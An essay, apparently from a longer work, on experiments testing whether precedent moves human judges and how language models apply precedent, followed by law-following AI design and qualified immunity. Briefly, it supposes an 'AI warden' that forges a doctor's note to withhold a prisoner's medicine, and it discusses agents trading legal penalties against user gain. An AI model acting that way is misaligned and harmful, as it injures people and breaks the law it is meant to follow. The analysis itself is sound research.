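Court statistics can show that judges agree, but not that precedent is the reason. To test whether it is, a researcher has to give many judges the same case and change only the precedent. Few researchers have tried, partly because sitting judges are hard to recruit. Holste and Spamann (2023) review this work in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* and call the effect of law in such experiments "puzzlingly weak".

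### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the international war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They chose that tribunal because few judges would already know its case law. The facts came from the case of Momčilo Perišić, Yugoslavia's highest-ranking general for much of the Bosnian war. He had supplied arms and personnel to the Bosnian Serb army, knowing it was committing war crimes. The only legal question was whether any substantial help counts as aiding a crime, or whether the help must be "specifically directed" at the crime. On the narrower reading, he was not guilty.

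Each judge received one of two earlier decisions by the tribunal's appeals chamber. One had rejected the "specific direction" requirement in more than twenty pages of argument, and the other had included it in a definition but hardly discussed it. Each judge also considered the case of one of two defendants, whose characters had no bearing on their guilt. One was a Serb nationalist who mocked the tribunal, and the other was a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and helped to lead a reconciliation commission.

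The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

With about 16 judges for each precedent, a gap of less than roughly 30 percentage points would look like chance, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The precedents were also weak, because both came from cases with different facts and their remarks on specific direction were arguably dicta. A judge could legitimately have declined to follow either one.

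The precedents were strong enough to influence law students, however. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares 31 of the federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools who decided the same case. The students' decisions varied with the precedent and not with the defendant, which was the opposite of the pattern among the judges. Perhaps the judges cared less about law, or perhaps they were quicker to see that the precedents did not bind them, as Llewellyn would expect of skilled readers. The second explanation would explain why the precedent had so little effect on the judges, but not why the defendant's character had so much.

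### The same case as its own precedent

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) extended the experiment to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Outside the United States, the study added a much stronger precedent, the tribunal's actual 2013 judgment overturning Perišić's conviction, with the names changed. The facts were identical and the outcome depended on the same question, so a judge who received this precedent had no basis for distinguishing it or discounting it as dictum.

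The table gives the results from an earlier version of the paper, *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (2020). The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

| Change to the case | Fall in the share of judges upholding the conviction | Likelihood by chance |
|---|---|---|
| From the hostile precedent to the weak favourable one | 5 percentage points | 19% |
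| From the hostile precedent to the strong favourable one | 6 percentage points | 16% |
| From the unsympathetic defendant to the sympathetic one | 9 percentage points | 6% |

Overall, 81% of the judges upheld the conviction. The gaps in the table imply that about 78% did so even when they were given an identical precedent that required the opposite result. An irrelevant number had a clearer effect than precedent did. The instructions for choosing a prison sentence included an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, and judges who saw a higher example tended to give longer sentences.

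The data allow for a larger effect of precedent than Spamann and colleagues suggest when they conclude that it cannot matter much more than such biases do. They estimate how far the odds of upholding the conviction fall when a judge gets the strong favourable precedent instead of the hostile one, and their 95% confidence interval extends to a fall by a factor of four. If 84% of judges uphold the conviction under the hostile precedent, such a fall would take the odds from 5.25 to 1 down to about 1.3 to 1, or 57%. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a drop of 27 percentage points, although even then most judges would have upheld the conviction despite the favourable precedent.

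It also reveals little about common-law judges. The American judges never saw the strong precedent, and only about one in five of the others did. About eight of the 42 Indian judges saw it, and all of them upheld the conviction. The judges were also playing members of the tribunal's highest court, considering an earlier decision of that court. Many top courts are allowed to depart from their own decisions, so the result does not show how a trial judge treats a higher court's ruling.

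China was the exception. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, report that 60% of the Chinese judges who read the strong precedent overturned the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those who read the others. China's highest court forbids judges to cite ordinary past decisions as the basis for a judgment, and only 29% of the judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons, but they spent about three times as long reading it as reading the statute. The 60% represents only about six judges, so the experiment needs repeating. If the effect was real, it accounts for the whole six-point gap in the table, and the judges from the other countries together showed almost no effect.

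### A car accident and a cap on damages

Judges might treat their own country's law with more respect than the law of an unfamiliar international tribunal. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, therefore gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a car accident. The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Of Kansas and Nebraska, one was the site of the accident and the other was home to both parties. The judges had to decide which state's law governed, which could determine whether damages were capped. Some were told to apply the traditional rule, which selects the law of the place of the accident, and others a flexible standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers also varied which party was more likeable, and they preregistered their analysis plan.

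They found "at best weak evidence" that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. A draft by Klerman and Spamann (2021) had called the evidence for the rule stronger. It also reported that many judges awarded full compensation when the law seemed to require a cap. Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that judges who should have used the flexible standard tended to decide by the old rule instead. This may have hidden a difference between the rule and the standard, since both groups were in effect using the rule. It also shows that a judge can ignore one state's law by following a legal rule learned elsewhere.

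The likeability of the parties made no detectable difference. The apparent effect of sympathy has shrunk from 45 percent among 32 judges to nine percentage points among 299, and then to nothing measurable in the accident case. Effects found in small experiments often shrink this way, because only a very large gap stands out from chance in a small group, and such a gap often exaggerates the true one. The later results weaken the 2016 evidence that judges respond to sympathy instead of law, but they add little evidence that judges respond to law.

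### Politically divided judges who agree about law

If neither precedent nor sympathy has much effect on judges' decisions, judges might simply be deciding cases according to their politics. *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 253 state judges and 800 members of the public. In one problem, participants decided whether people who had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve had violated a statute against depositing "junk" or "debris". In one version, the people were aid workers leaving water for migrants crossing the border illegally. In the other, they were building a border fence and meant to drink the water themselves. The other problem concerned a police officer who leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre, which either offered abortion services or counselled against abortion.

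The public read the statutes in line with their values. Among people who favoured social hierarchy and individualism, 77% said the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41% said so of the fence builders. Among people with the opposite outlook, the figures were 52% and 74%. Across both problems, a member of the public was 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when that result suited their values. For judges the estimate was minus 5 points, give or take 12, which is consistent with no political effect. Practising lawyers were similar to the judges, while law students fell between the judges and the public.

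When asked about the risks of climate change or legal marijuana, the judges divided along the same political lines as the public. They were neutral only when doing legal work. Kahan and colleagues attribute this neutrality to Llewellyn's situation sense, a trained eye for familiar types of dispute. Most judges found that there had been no littering and that the police officer had committed a violation, although the wording of both statutes allowed either answer.

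This is good evidence against political bias as large as the public's, though a bias of a few points could have gone undetected. It doesn't conflict with the finding that Democratic and Republican appointees vote differently in contested fields. The law in those fields may call for a value judgment, whereas the water carriers' purpose was legally irrelevant. The result also doesn't show that precedent influences judges, since the researchers did not vary any precedent and judges with the same training can reach the same answer without the influence of an earlier case.

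### Why real courts look more orderly

The laboratory results seem hard to reconcile with the low dissent rates of real courts. In the war-crimes experiment, 81% of the judges upheld the conviction. If three judges from the experiment sat together and voted as they had alone, the panel would divide 46% of the time (1 − 0.81³ − 0.19³). Judges in the federal courts of appeals dissent in perhaps 1.4% of appeals.

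The choice of case could explain most of this difference. The researchers deliberately picked a close case, while Edwards estimated that 5–15% of appeals have no clear answer. If those appeals divided judges as much as the war-crimes case did and the others didn't divide them at all, 2–7% of panels would split. Judges' reluctance to publish a disagreement could explain the rest of the difference.

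But agreement among judges is not evidence that they are following precedent. In the war-crimes experiment, four-fifths of the judges gave the same answer although they had read precedents that pointed in opposite directions. Spamann and colleagues suspect that the gravity of the crimes influenced them. Dissent rates on real courts would be just as low if judges there agreed for similar reasons rather than because of precedent.

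Another possibility is that precedent affects judges only when it is binding and closely matches the new case. Spamann and colleagues accept that lower courts follow clear rulings from above. Every US court has respected *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), in which the Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to same-sex marriage. But a lower-court judge who defied it would expect to be reversed, so obedience alone doesn't show that judges feel bound. *Obergefell* cited more than 100 precedents, none of them directly on point, and Spamann and colleagues expect precedent to have little effect in cases like that. Researchers could test this by giving trial judges a higher court's ruling and varying how closely its facts match the new case. If the ruling had more effect when the facts were more similar, the weakness of the precedents used in earlier experiments would explain much of their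 failure to find an effect.

Laboratory experiments also lack some of the features that Llewellyn thought made appeals predictable. The judges in the war-crimes experiment had an agreed record, a single issue, briefs from both sides and a duty to give reasons, but no colleagues, oral argument or prospect of appeal. Lack of time was probably not the main problem, since they spent an average of 35 minutes on the documents and most finished early. Researchers could test the effects of colleagues and review by randomly assigning some judges to panels of three and telling half of all the judges that a higher court would review their decisions. If precedent affected decisions only under those conditions, that would show that the institutional setting makes judges follow it.

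Larger samples would show whether the small effects are real, but experiments on real courts would be more convincing. *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) shows that they are possible. Law students wrote Wikipedia articles about decided cases, and the articles led judges to cite those cases more often and influenced the wording of their judgments. However, a judge may cite a case after choosing the winner, so the citations don't show that precedent affected the result. *Bias in Choice of Law* (Klerman 2023) combines an experiment with a database of real vehicle-accident cases, so researchers can check whether a bias in one also appears in the other. Researchers could also compare the decisions of the same lower-court judges before and after a top court reverses a rule. If judges who had preferred the old rule promptly changed their decisions,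 that would be strong evidence that precedent moves them.

### Written doctrine or judges' conduct as the target

These experiments show that the doctrine courts write down and what judges do are different alignment targets, though a developer could easily confuse them. Case reports can mislead about what judges do, either by including factors that didn't affect a decision or by omitting factors that did. The American judges wrote about a precedent that had no detectable effect on their decisions and left out the defendant's character, which did have an effect. Most of the Chinese judges left out a precedent that apparently changed their decisions.

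A model that learns from judicial opinions will mainly learn the reasons judges consider respectable. The legal scholar Eric Posner calls such reasoning the "official story" of law in a 2026 lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that the language model GPT-4o, given the war-crimes appeal, followed the precedent and disregarded the defendant's character, as the students had. A model trained to predict who wins would also learn the other influences on judges, but only where case reports record the relevant facts.

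An agent aligned to written doctrine can act differently from one aligned to judges' conduct. Suppose an insurer's agent has to decide how much to offer an injured driver, and the governing law caps damages below the driver's losses. An agent that follows doctrine offers the capped amount, while one that follows judges' conduct offers more if it has learned that judges often award full compensation anyway. Neither offer is clearly illegal, but the developer has to decide which one to reward.

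Written doctrine seems the better choice when judges depart from it by mistake. According to Posner, the judges in the accident experiment sometimes made factual or legal errors. Nobody would want an agent to copy those errors, and an appeals court might correct them. The choice is harder when most judges depart from the doctrine in the same way and higher courts let them, because the written rule then no longer describes how courts will treat the people it governs.

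O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal that an agent should predict how a court would rule falls between the two targets. They already exclude predictions that depend on bribery or hidden evidence. A developer would probably want to exclude sympathy too, because otherwise the repair shop's agent might take less care of a laptop whose owner a judge was likely to dislike. But each exclusion moves the forecast away from what courts do and toward what they write.

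## Experiments on language models that apply precedent

A developer who chooses written doctrine as the target needs a system that applies it reliably. Language models have applied doctrine more reliably than judges in the same experiments, but those experiments supplied the law along with the facts. Other researchers have tested models on harder material, such as overruled precedents and appeals that divided the judges.

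### Models in the judges' place

In the war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran then rewrote the instructions several ways to make it decide more like a federal judge, but none worked. Most of the other models they tried behaved much as GPT-4o did.

The facts closely follow a real appeal, so the case may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Memory of the real outcome can't explain the result, though, because it would have favoured the same answer whichever precedent the model received. The two precedents also contradict each other and are ten years apart, so a lawyer who knew both would have had a reason to prefer the later one, but GPT-4o tended to follow whichever one it was given.

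In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the car-accident experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5. A passenger has suffered $750,000 in pain and lost enjoyment of life. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska does not, so the amount the passenger can recover depends on which state's law applies. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in every trial, while the 61 federal judges had done so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Only older models without a reasoning step did worse than the judges, and only slightly.

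A score of 52% is about what random guessing between two states would give, but a judge could also score 50% by always applying the law of the state where the accident happened. That is Wyoming's rule, so the judge would be right in every Wyoming case. The judge would be wrong in every South Dakota case, because the researchers designed those cases so that South Dakota's flexible standard would select the other state, where both parties lived. Klerman and Spamann found that judges leaned towards the old rule even in South Dakota, so part of the gap between GPT-5 and the judges may come from judges making the same mistake.

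Posner and Saran accept that a judge who chose the accident state in South Dakota may have been using discretion that the flexible standard allows, rather than making a mistake. If so, GPT-5's perfect score in those cases shows only that it always made the choice the researchers had marked as correct.

Every participant, human or model, also received findings of fact, a memorandum from each side and the full text of every authority cited. This setup tests whether a model follows a rule it is given, but it can't show whether the law had one answer. Suppose a researcher gave a model the broad version of the bicycle holding and then the narrower one. A model that followed each version would make the laptop shop pay under the first and not under the second. It would score 100% both times, but the researcher still wouldn't know which version was the law.

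The 2025 version of the war-crimes paper argued that the judges' apparent weakness was a strength, because they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. The US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, with some amusement, a companion argument that GPT-4o decided like the students, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o is a worse judge too. That inference is shaky, since students might be worse judges for other reasons, such as knowing less law. Whether rule-following makes a worse judge also matters less for an AI agent, which has no authority to develop the law, so sticking to the rule suits it well in the settled core. The habit is more dangerous where a rule's words cover something its purpose does not, as with Fuller's example of an army truck on a pedestal in a park that bans vehicles.

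### When a rule conflicts with justice

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied that danger directly. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, models from 2024 and 2025, with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The six experiments used short invented cases about the tension between legal rules and justice and produced about 50,000 decisions.

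Unlike people, who balanced law and justice, the models largely ignored justice in their decisions and reasons when instructed to follow the law. When instructed to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. The models' formalism is therefore more a response to instructions than a fixed trait, and a developer who wants a law-following agent would have to stop users from switching off that formalism with a single sentence.

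Supplying precedents had little effect on the models, although it did affect people. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of precedent on GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal. GPT-4o may have relied on the precedent there to find out what the rule was. A precedent has little effect when a model already has a clear rule and nearly always follows it.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that an agent should predict how a court would decide. When Katz and Zamir asked the models to predict judges' decisions instead of making their own, the models became somewhat less formalistic but remained far more rigid than people. An insurer's agent built on such a model would probably expect courts to enforce a damages cap more strictly than they do. A developer might correct this by training the model on case outcomes.

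### Recognizing an overruled case

An agent that follows any precedent it is given needs to know whether that precedent is still law. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, each consisting of a decision and the earlier one it overruled. The models received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words.

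In the first of three tasks, the model had to name every case that the decision overruled. The second asked whether the later case overruled the earlier one. The model could answer true, false or unknown, and the right answer was always "true". The third reversed the question and asked whether the earlier case overruled the later one, which is impossible. The table gives the share of correct answers in the October 2025 paper.

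| Model | Names the overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the impossible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

A model that answered "false" to everything would score 100% in the last column and 0% in the column before it, so the last column's scores are less impressive than they look. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right case 173 times but, oddly, confirmed only 100 of the overrulings when the question supplied the name, and answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times and wrongly said "false" 55 times. Gemini's kind of failure is safer for an agent, since an agent that reports doubt can check a database or ask a lawyer.

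Some wrong answers were incomplete, such as a response that named only one of the two earlier decisions overruled by *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). Others were invented, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite said that a 1914 decision had overruled a case from 1925. Older language also caused errors. GPT-5 found the overruled case in 82% of the pairs since 1954 but in only 35% of those before 1882, though only 17 pairs were that old.

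All five models date from 2025, and models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to current ones. The test has limits that would remain with newer models. It contains no pairs in which the later court discussed a precedent and left it standing, so it can't measure how often a model says a precedent has been overruled when it is still good law. It also includes only decisions that a majority expressly overruled, which a legal database can flag for an agent. It leaves out changes that are harder to detect, such as the Court's slow narrowing of *Humphrey's Executor* and its announcement that it had abandoned *Lemon* long ago.

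### Past cases with altered outcomes

The fact that a precedent is still valid doesn't determine how much weight a model should give it. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (November 2026), Yao, Chen and colleagues varied the facts of past cases separately from their recorded outcomes. The study used requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims under nine written policies, rather than lawsuits.

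In one request, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work, but excludes minor inconveniences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six tries. The researchers then showed it three weaker requests, including one from guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour. The model refused the new request in all six tries when the weaker requests were listed as refused, and approved it in all six when they were listed as approved.

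One reason it gave for approving was that the hot water was "a special amenity that does not function". This argument relies on the policy, which had not changed, although the recorded outcomes had. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner similarly warned in his 2026 lecture that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what motivates its decisions.

Yao and colleagues repeated the procedure on 65 requests, chosen because DeepSeek's answers to them were divided. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the time without any past cases. The table shows its approval rate when it was given three past cases.

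| Past cases shown to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Recorded as approved | No outcome recorded | Recorded as denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that call for denial | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |
| Facts that call for approval | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |

Changing the recorded outcomes from "denied" to "approved" raised the approval rate by 39.1 percentage points on average. Yao and colleagues treat this as a risk, because past decisions may be wrong and the written policy is supposed to govern. But a common lawyer might recognize the pattern of approvals. DeepSeek approved most often when weak past cases had won, and a stronger claim should succeed if a weaker one did. It approved least often when strong past cases had lost, and a weaker claim should fail if a stronger one did. Approval rates fell in between when weak past cases had lost or strong ones had won, since a court could distinguish those cases.

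The resemblance is only rough, since the past cases often depended on a different clause of the policy. But it shows why copying past decisions can be right for one target and wrong for another. At a refund desk, a mistaken past decision has no authority over the policy, so copying it repeats the mistake, but a lower court must follow a binding precedent even if the higher court got the law wrong.

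The effect of recorded outcomes varied between models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also shifted towards them, by 11 to 36 points depending on the set of past cases. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no detectable shift towards them, and Sol moved about eight points away from them with one set. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. With that same set, "approved" outcomes raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

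The strongest models were told to apply the written criteria and were not told that the past decisions were binding, so ignoring the outcomes was a reasonable way to follow their instructions. The result therefore doesn't show that these models would ignore binding precedent. A developer of law-following AI needs an experiment in which the instructions say that some of the past decisions come from a higher court and that the model has to follow or distinguish them. DeepSeek's response to the opposite instruction suggests that such instructions may work only in part. Telling it not to rely on recorded decisions reduced their effect from 39 points to 29, and warning it that they might be wrong reduced it to 22.

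The facts of past cases affected the larger models even when the researchers removed the outcomes. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing strong past cases than after seeing weak ones. The models may have responded to what the new request lacked, which is close to what a lawyer does when distinguishing a precedent. Or the strong cases may have made the new request look worse by comparison, which would not be legal reasoning. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

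Supplying past cases could make the strongest models less accurate. Three people who had not seen the researchers' answers judged 40 of the requests from the written policy and agreed on whether to approve or deny 39 of them. Without past cases, GPT-6.1 Sol matched them in 94.9% of its decisions. When a keyword search supplied similar cases, all correctly decided, Sol's agreement fell by about 15 percentage points and Opus 5.5's by about 20. The supplied cases were artificial near-copies, so a search of real case reports might do less harm. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that looking up more cases makes an agent more reliable.

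### Close questions and unstable answers

To test models on difficult questions of law, researchers have used appeals with a dissent, because competent judges read the same law and disagreed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, all models from 2024, which party should win such disputes. Posner and Saran report that the models often gave different answers to exactly the same question, some of them on up to half of the questions. This happened even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

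Unstable answers limit a model's accuracy. If a question has one right answer and a model finds for the plaintiff in 60% of tries, it can't be right more than 60% of the time. But stable answers aren't necessarily accurate, since a model that finds for the plaintiff every time may be wrong every time. And if the law leaves the question open, as Hart thought it sometimes does, a stable answer shows that the model habitually makes the same choice. If a million repair shops used agents with that habit, every customer would be treated alike, but the agents' reading of the law would be no more correct than that of agents whose answers varied.

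Several researchers have found that models vary less than people, and far less in Katz and Zamir's experiments. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude models with 123 retired judges who sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper presents this closeness as a sign of greater accuracy, but notes that nobody knows the correct sentence.

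Closeness to the judges' average is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose three judges impose sentences of four, six and eight years. Their average is six years, and their sentences differ from it by an average of one year and four months. A model that imposes five years is only one year away, so it does better by this measure. But if the right sentence is eight years, the model is wrong by three years and the judges by an average of two. The measure works only if the judges' average is close to right, and judges who share a bias would all shift that average in the same direction.

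These experiments on variability don't contradict Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who tested models on different questions. Models tend to answer consistently when the materials state a rule, but the 2024 models gave inconsistent answers on appeals that had divided judges. This suggests that an agent could put the same legal question to its model many times, in different words, and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning that the law on that question is unsettled.

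The refund experiments show how rough that warning would be. Yao and colleagues selected their 65 requests because DeepSeek approved each of them in between 25% and 75% of four tries. Only 24 stayed in that range over 34 more tries, so a handful of repetitions is not enough to tell whether a model is divided. One model's wavering also does not prove that the rules are open. On the requests given to both people and GPT-6.1 Sol, the model agreed with the human consensus almost every time, although DeepSeek had been divided over them. It is more dangerous when a model has a strong habit, because it would answer an open question consistently and so give no warning.

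### Models that hear an argument

A model's answer may also depend on who argues the case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (April 2026), Suttle and Lillis built an experiment from 15 appeals with dissents, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Some language models wrote arguments of varying quality for each side, and others acted as judges. If a judge model tends to side with the party that has the better advocate, its decisions depend more on the advocacy than on the law.

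The experiment does not count all persuasion as a fault. A judge must be open to argument to give the parties a hearing, but must also decide the case rather than always agree with the best speaker. The original judges disagreed about all 15 appeals, so there is no agreed right answer to use in deciding how much persuasion is too much. The experiment can compare models with one another and show whether irrelevant features, such as the order of the arguments, change the result.

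Suttle and Lillis included Irish cases partly because models were probably trained on much less Irish law than American law. They reasoned that a model might be easier to sway where it has less law to draw on. Earlier research they review, which did not concern legal questions, found that larger models and models with a reasoning step were harder to persuade. Posner and Saran note Coan and Surden's finding that models' answers to constitutional questions were sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

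Suttle and Lillis also ran trials with only one advocate, and report that hearing both sides changes the demands on a model and how persuadable it appears. An AI agent usually hears only one side. The shop owner can tell it that the bicycle case concerned only a loan to a neighbour, that every repairer uses specialists and that the customer would surely agree, and the customer is not there to reply. If the first argument fails, the owner can try a better one or have another AI system write a hundred. A developer could give the agent a second model to argue for the absent customer. That would restore one of the conditions that Llewellyn thought made appeals predictable, though a clever argument could still win on either side.

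A fuller test of case law as a target would use real appeals decided after a model's training ended, so that it could not have learned the results. Researchers would supply the earlier cases, and the model would have to infer the rule. If the judges were unanimous, researchers could compare the model's answer with the court's, though judges sometimes keep a disagreement private. If the judges divided, the model would get little credit for picking the winner and would score well by reporting that the law was unsettled and identifying the precedents supporting each side.

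## Qualified immunity as a test of the clearly-established-law standard

An agent that can tell when the law is unsettled still needs a rule for how to act when it is. The simplest rule that fits the settled-core reply is the clear-violation standard, under which the agent refuses only clearly illegal acts. American judges have applied a similar test to government officials since 1982, and they often disagree about what is clear.

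### What advocates have proposed

In a 2022 blog post, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe outlined in pseudocode (a program sketched in ordinary words) how a law-following agent might decide whether to do something for its user:

- If the act is clearly illegal, the agent does not do it.
- If the act may be illegal, the agent gives an adviser all the relevant information without slanting it and asks what legal consequences to expect. It then weighs those consequences against the benefit to the user and decides.
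- Otherwise, the agent does it.

The adviser could be a human lawyer or another AI system. The adviser would imagine an ideal lawsuit in which everyone knew the relevant facts, so the agent could not make an act seem to carry less liability by planning to hide it.

This is stricter than a pure clear-violation standard, because the agent takes advice on doubtful acts instead of treating them as permitted. But the agent then compares the expected penalty with the user's benefit, so it could still break the law for a user with enough to gain. O'Keefe and colleagues reject that approach in their 2025 article. They compare a merely loyal agent to Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of its penalties, and argue that developers can build agents that treat the law as an obligation. They don't say how strictly an agent should obey, but they would let it run some legal risk, partly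 because it can be hard to predict how a law will apply.

In one example, the law is clear. A prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to prevent permanent damage to his eyesight. He is rude to a guard, so the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacy to withhold the medicine, and he suffers the damage. The prisoner could probably win damages from a human warden, because the Supreme Court said in *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976) that prison staff violate the Constitution if they intentionally interfere with prescribed treatment. If an "AI warden" forged the note, he might get nothing. He could not sue the AI because it is not a legal person. The medical staff believed the note, and in some states the government is immune.

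O'Keefe and colleagues use the AI warden to show that replacing an official with an agent can remove the victim's remedy. They conclude that only agents shown to follow the law rigorously should hold such jobs. They do not propose that an agent should refuse only what precedent has clearly forbidden. That standard is an extrapolation from the settled-core reply, and so is the use of immunity law to test it. The standard would work in this example if the agent read *Estelle* as O'Keefe and colleagues do, because the agent would refuse to forge the note.

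### How American courts decide what is clear

A federal statute of 1871, now known as Section 1983, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Judges created qualified immunity as a defence to such claims. In *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), a suit against two aides to President Nixon, the Supreme Court held that officials do not have to pay damages unless they violated clearly established rights that a reasonable person would have known about. The justices worried that fear of lawsuits would make officials timid. They also wanted to let judges dismiss weak claims early, without a trial over what an official had been thinking.

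The justices soon had to decide how specific the established right must be. In *Anderson v. Creighton* (1987), an FBI agent had searched a family's home without a warrant because he thought a bank robber was there. Justice Scalia wrote that the well-known right against unreasonable searches was too general to use as the test, because a plaintiff could describe almost any claim as the violation of an abstract right. The law had to be clear enough for a reasonable official to understand that the particular act was unlawful, even if no court had ruled on that very act.

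In *Ashcroft v. al-Kidd* (2011), the Supreme Court raised the standard by requiring existing precedent to put the question "beyond debate". In *Mullenix v. Luna* (2015), a Texas trooper tried to end a chase by firing at a speeding car from a bridge, although he had no training in the tactic and other officers had laid spikes across the road. He killed the driver, and the Court granted him immunity because earlier decisions on car chases did not clearly forbid shooting in those circumstances.

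Plaintiffs can also overcome immunity without a close precedent if the violation is obvious. In *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), Alabama guards handcuffed a prisoner to a hitching post for seven hours in the sun. The Supreme Court denied them immunity and said officials can have fair notice that their conduct is unlawful even in new circumstances. In *Taylor v. Riojas* (2020), Texas prison staff kept a man for six days in two cells, one covered in human waste and the other freezing, with sewage on the floor. The appeals court granted immunity partly because no precedent clearly covered so short a stay. The Supreme Court reversed, concluding that no reasonable officer could have thought such treatment lawful.

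### The problem of generality returns

Deciding whether the law is clear requires deciding how broadly to read a precedent, so a developer can't avoid that decision by adopting a clear-violation standard. If the bicycle case establishes that a repairer may not hand over a customer's goods without permission, the law on the laptop is clear and the agent must refuse to book the courier. If the question is instead whether a repairer may send a laptop to a specialist, no court has answered it, and the agent may book the courier.

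The results in immunity cases vary accordingly. The table describes what the plaintiffs alleged.

| Case | What the officials did | Closest earlier decisions | Immunity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hope* (2002) | Handcuffed a prisoner to a post in the sun | Rulings against similar restraints, such as handcuffing prisoners to a fence | No |
| *Mullenix* (2015) | Shot at a fleeing car from a bridge | Mixed rulings on car chases | Yes |
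| *Jessop v. City of Fresno* (2019) | Stole money and coins during a search | Other appeals courts disagreed | Yes |
| *Taylor* (2020) | Held a prisoner in filthy cells for six days | None that the appeals court thought close enough | No |
| *Smith v. Kind* (2026) | Held a prisoner naked in a freezing cell for 23 hours | Rulings on other cold cells | Yes |
| *Zorn v. Linton* (2026) | Used a painful wristlock on a protester | A ruling involving the same hold | Yes |

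In June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the appeals court's decision in *Smith*, and Sotomayor dissented (*Antonio M. Smith v. John Kind, et al*, 2026). The appeals court had agreed that the officers violated the prisoner's rights, but granted them immunity because it had never ruled on closely similar facts. Techdirt's *Sotomayor Trashes SCOTUS Majority For Cherry-Picking Qualified Immunity Cases To Reverse* (2026) quotes the dissent's account of the appeals court's 2006 decision about guards who left a prisoner naked for five days in a cell with cool air blowing into it. It is hard to see why that case was too different from *Smith* to serve as precedent when no precedent was needed in *Taylor*.

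The clearest recent example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zorn v. Linton* (2026). Shela Linton took part in a sit-in at the Vermont capitol in 2015 and refused to leave when the building closed. Sergeant Jacob Zorn twisted her arm behind her back, put pressure on her wrist and lifted her to her feet. She said he permanently injured her wrist and shoulder. In 2004, the appeals court for the region had allowed a jury to hear claims by protesters whom police had lifted with the same hold. In Linton's case, the appeals court concluded that its 2004 decision had clearly established a rule against the gratuitous use of such holds on people who resist only passively.

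The Supreme Court reversed in an unsigned opinion. It said that the 2004 case had also involved other kinds of force, that nothing indicated the officers in that case had given a warning, and that the earlier court had found only that a jury *could* call the force excessive. It added that an officer could not tell from a rule against "gratuitous" pain which pain is gratuitous. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that police in the 2004 case had tried persuasion first, and that the majority was in effect demanding an identical case.

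The thirteen judges split eight to five on whether the law was clearly established, which requires the question to be beyond debate. The trial judge, one of the three appeals judges and six justices thought it was not, while two appeals judges and three justices thought it was. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices considered the case at nine conferences before deciding it.

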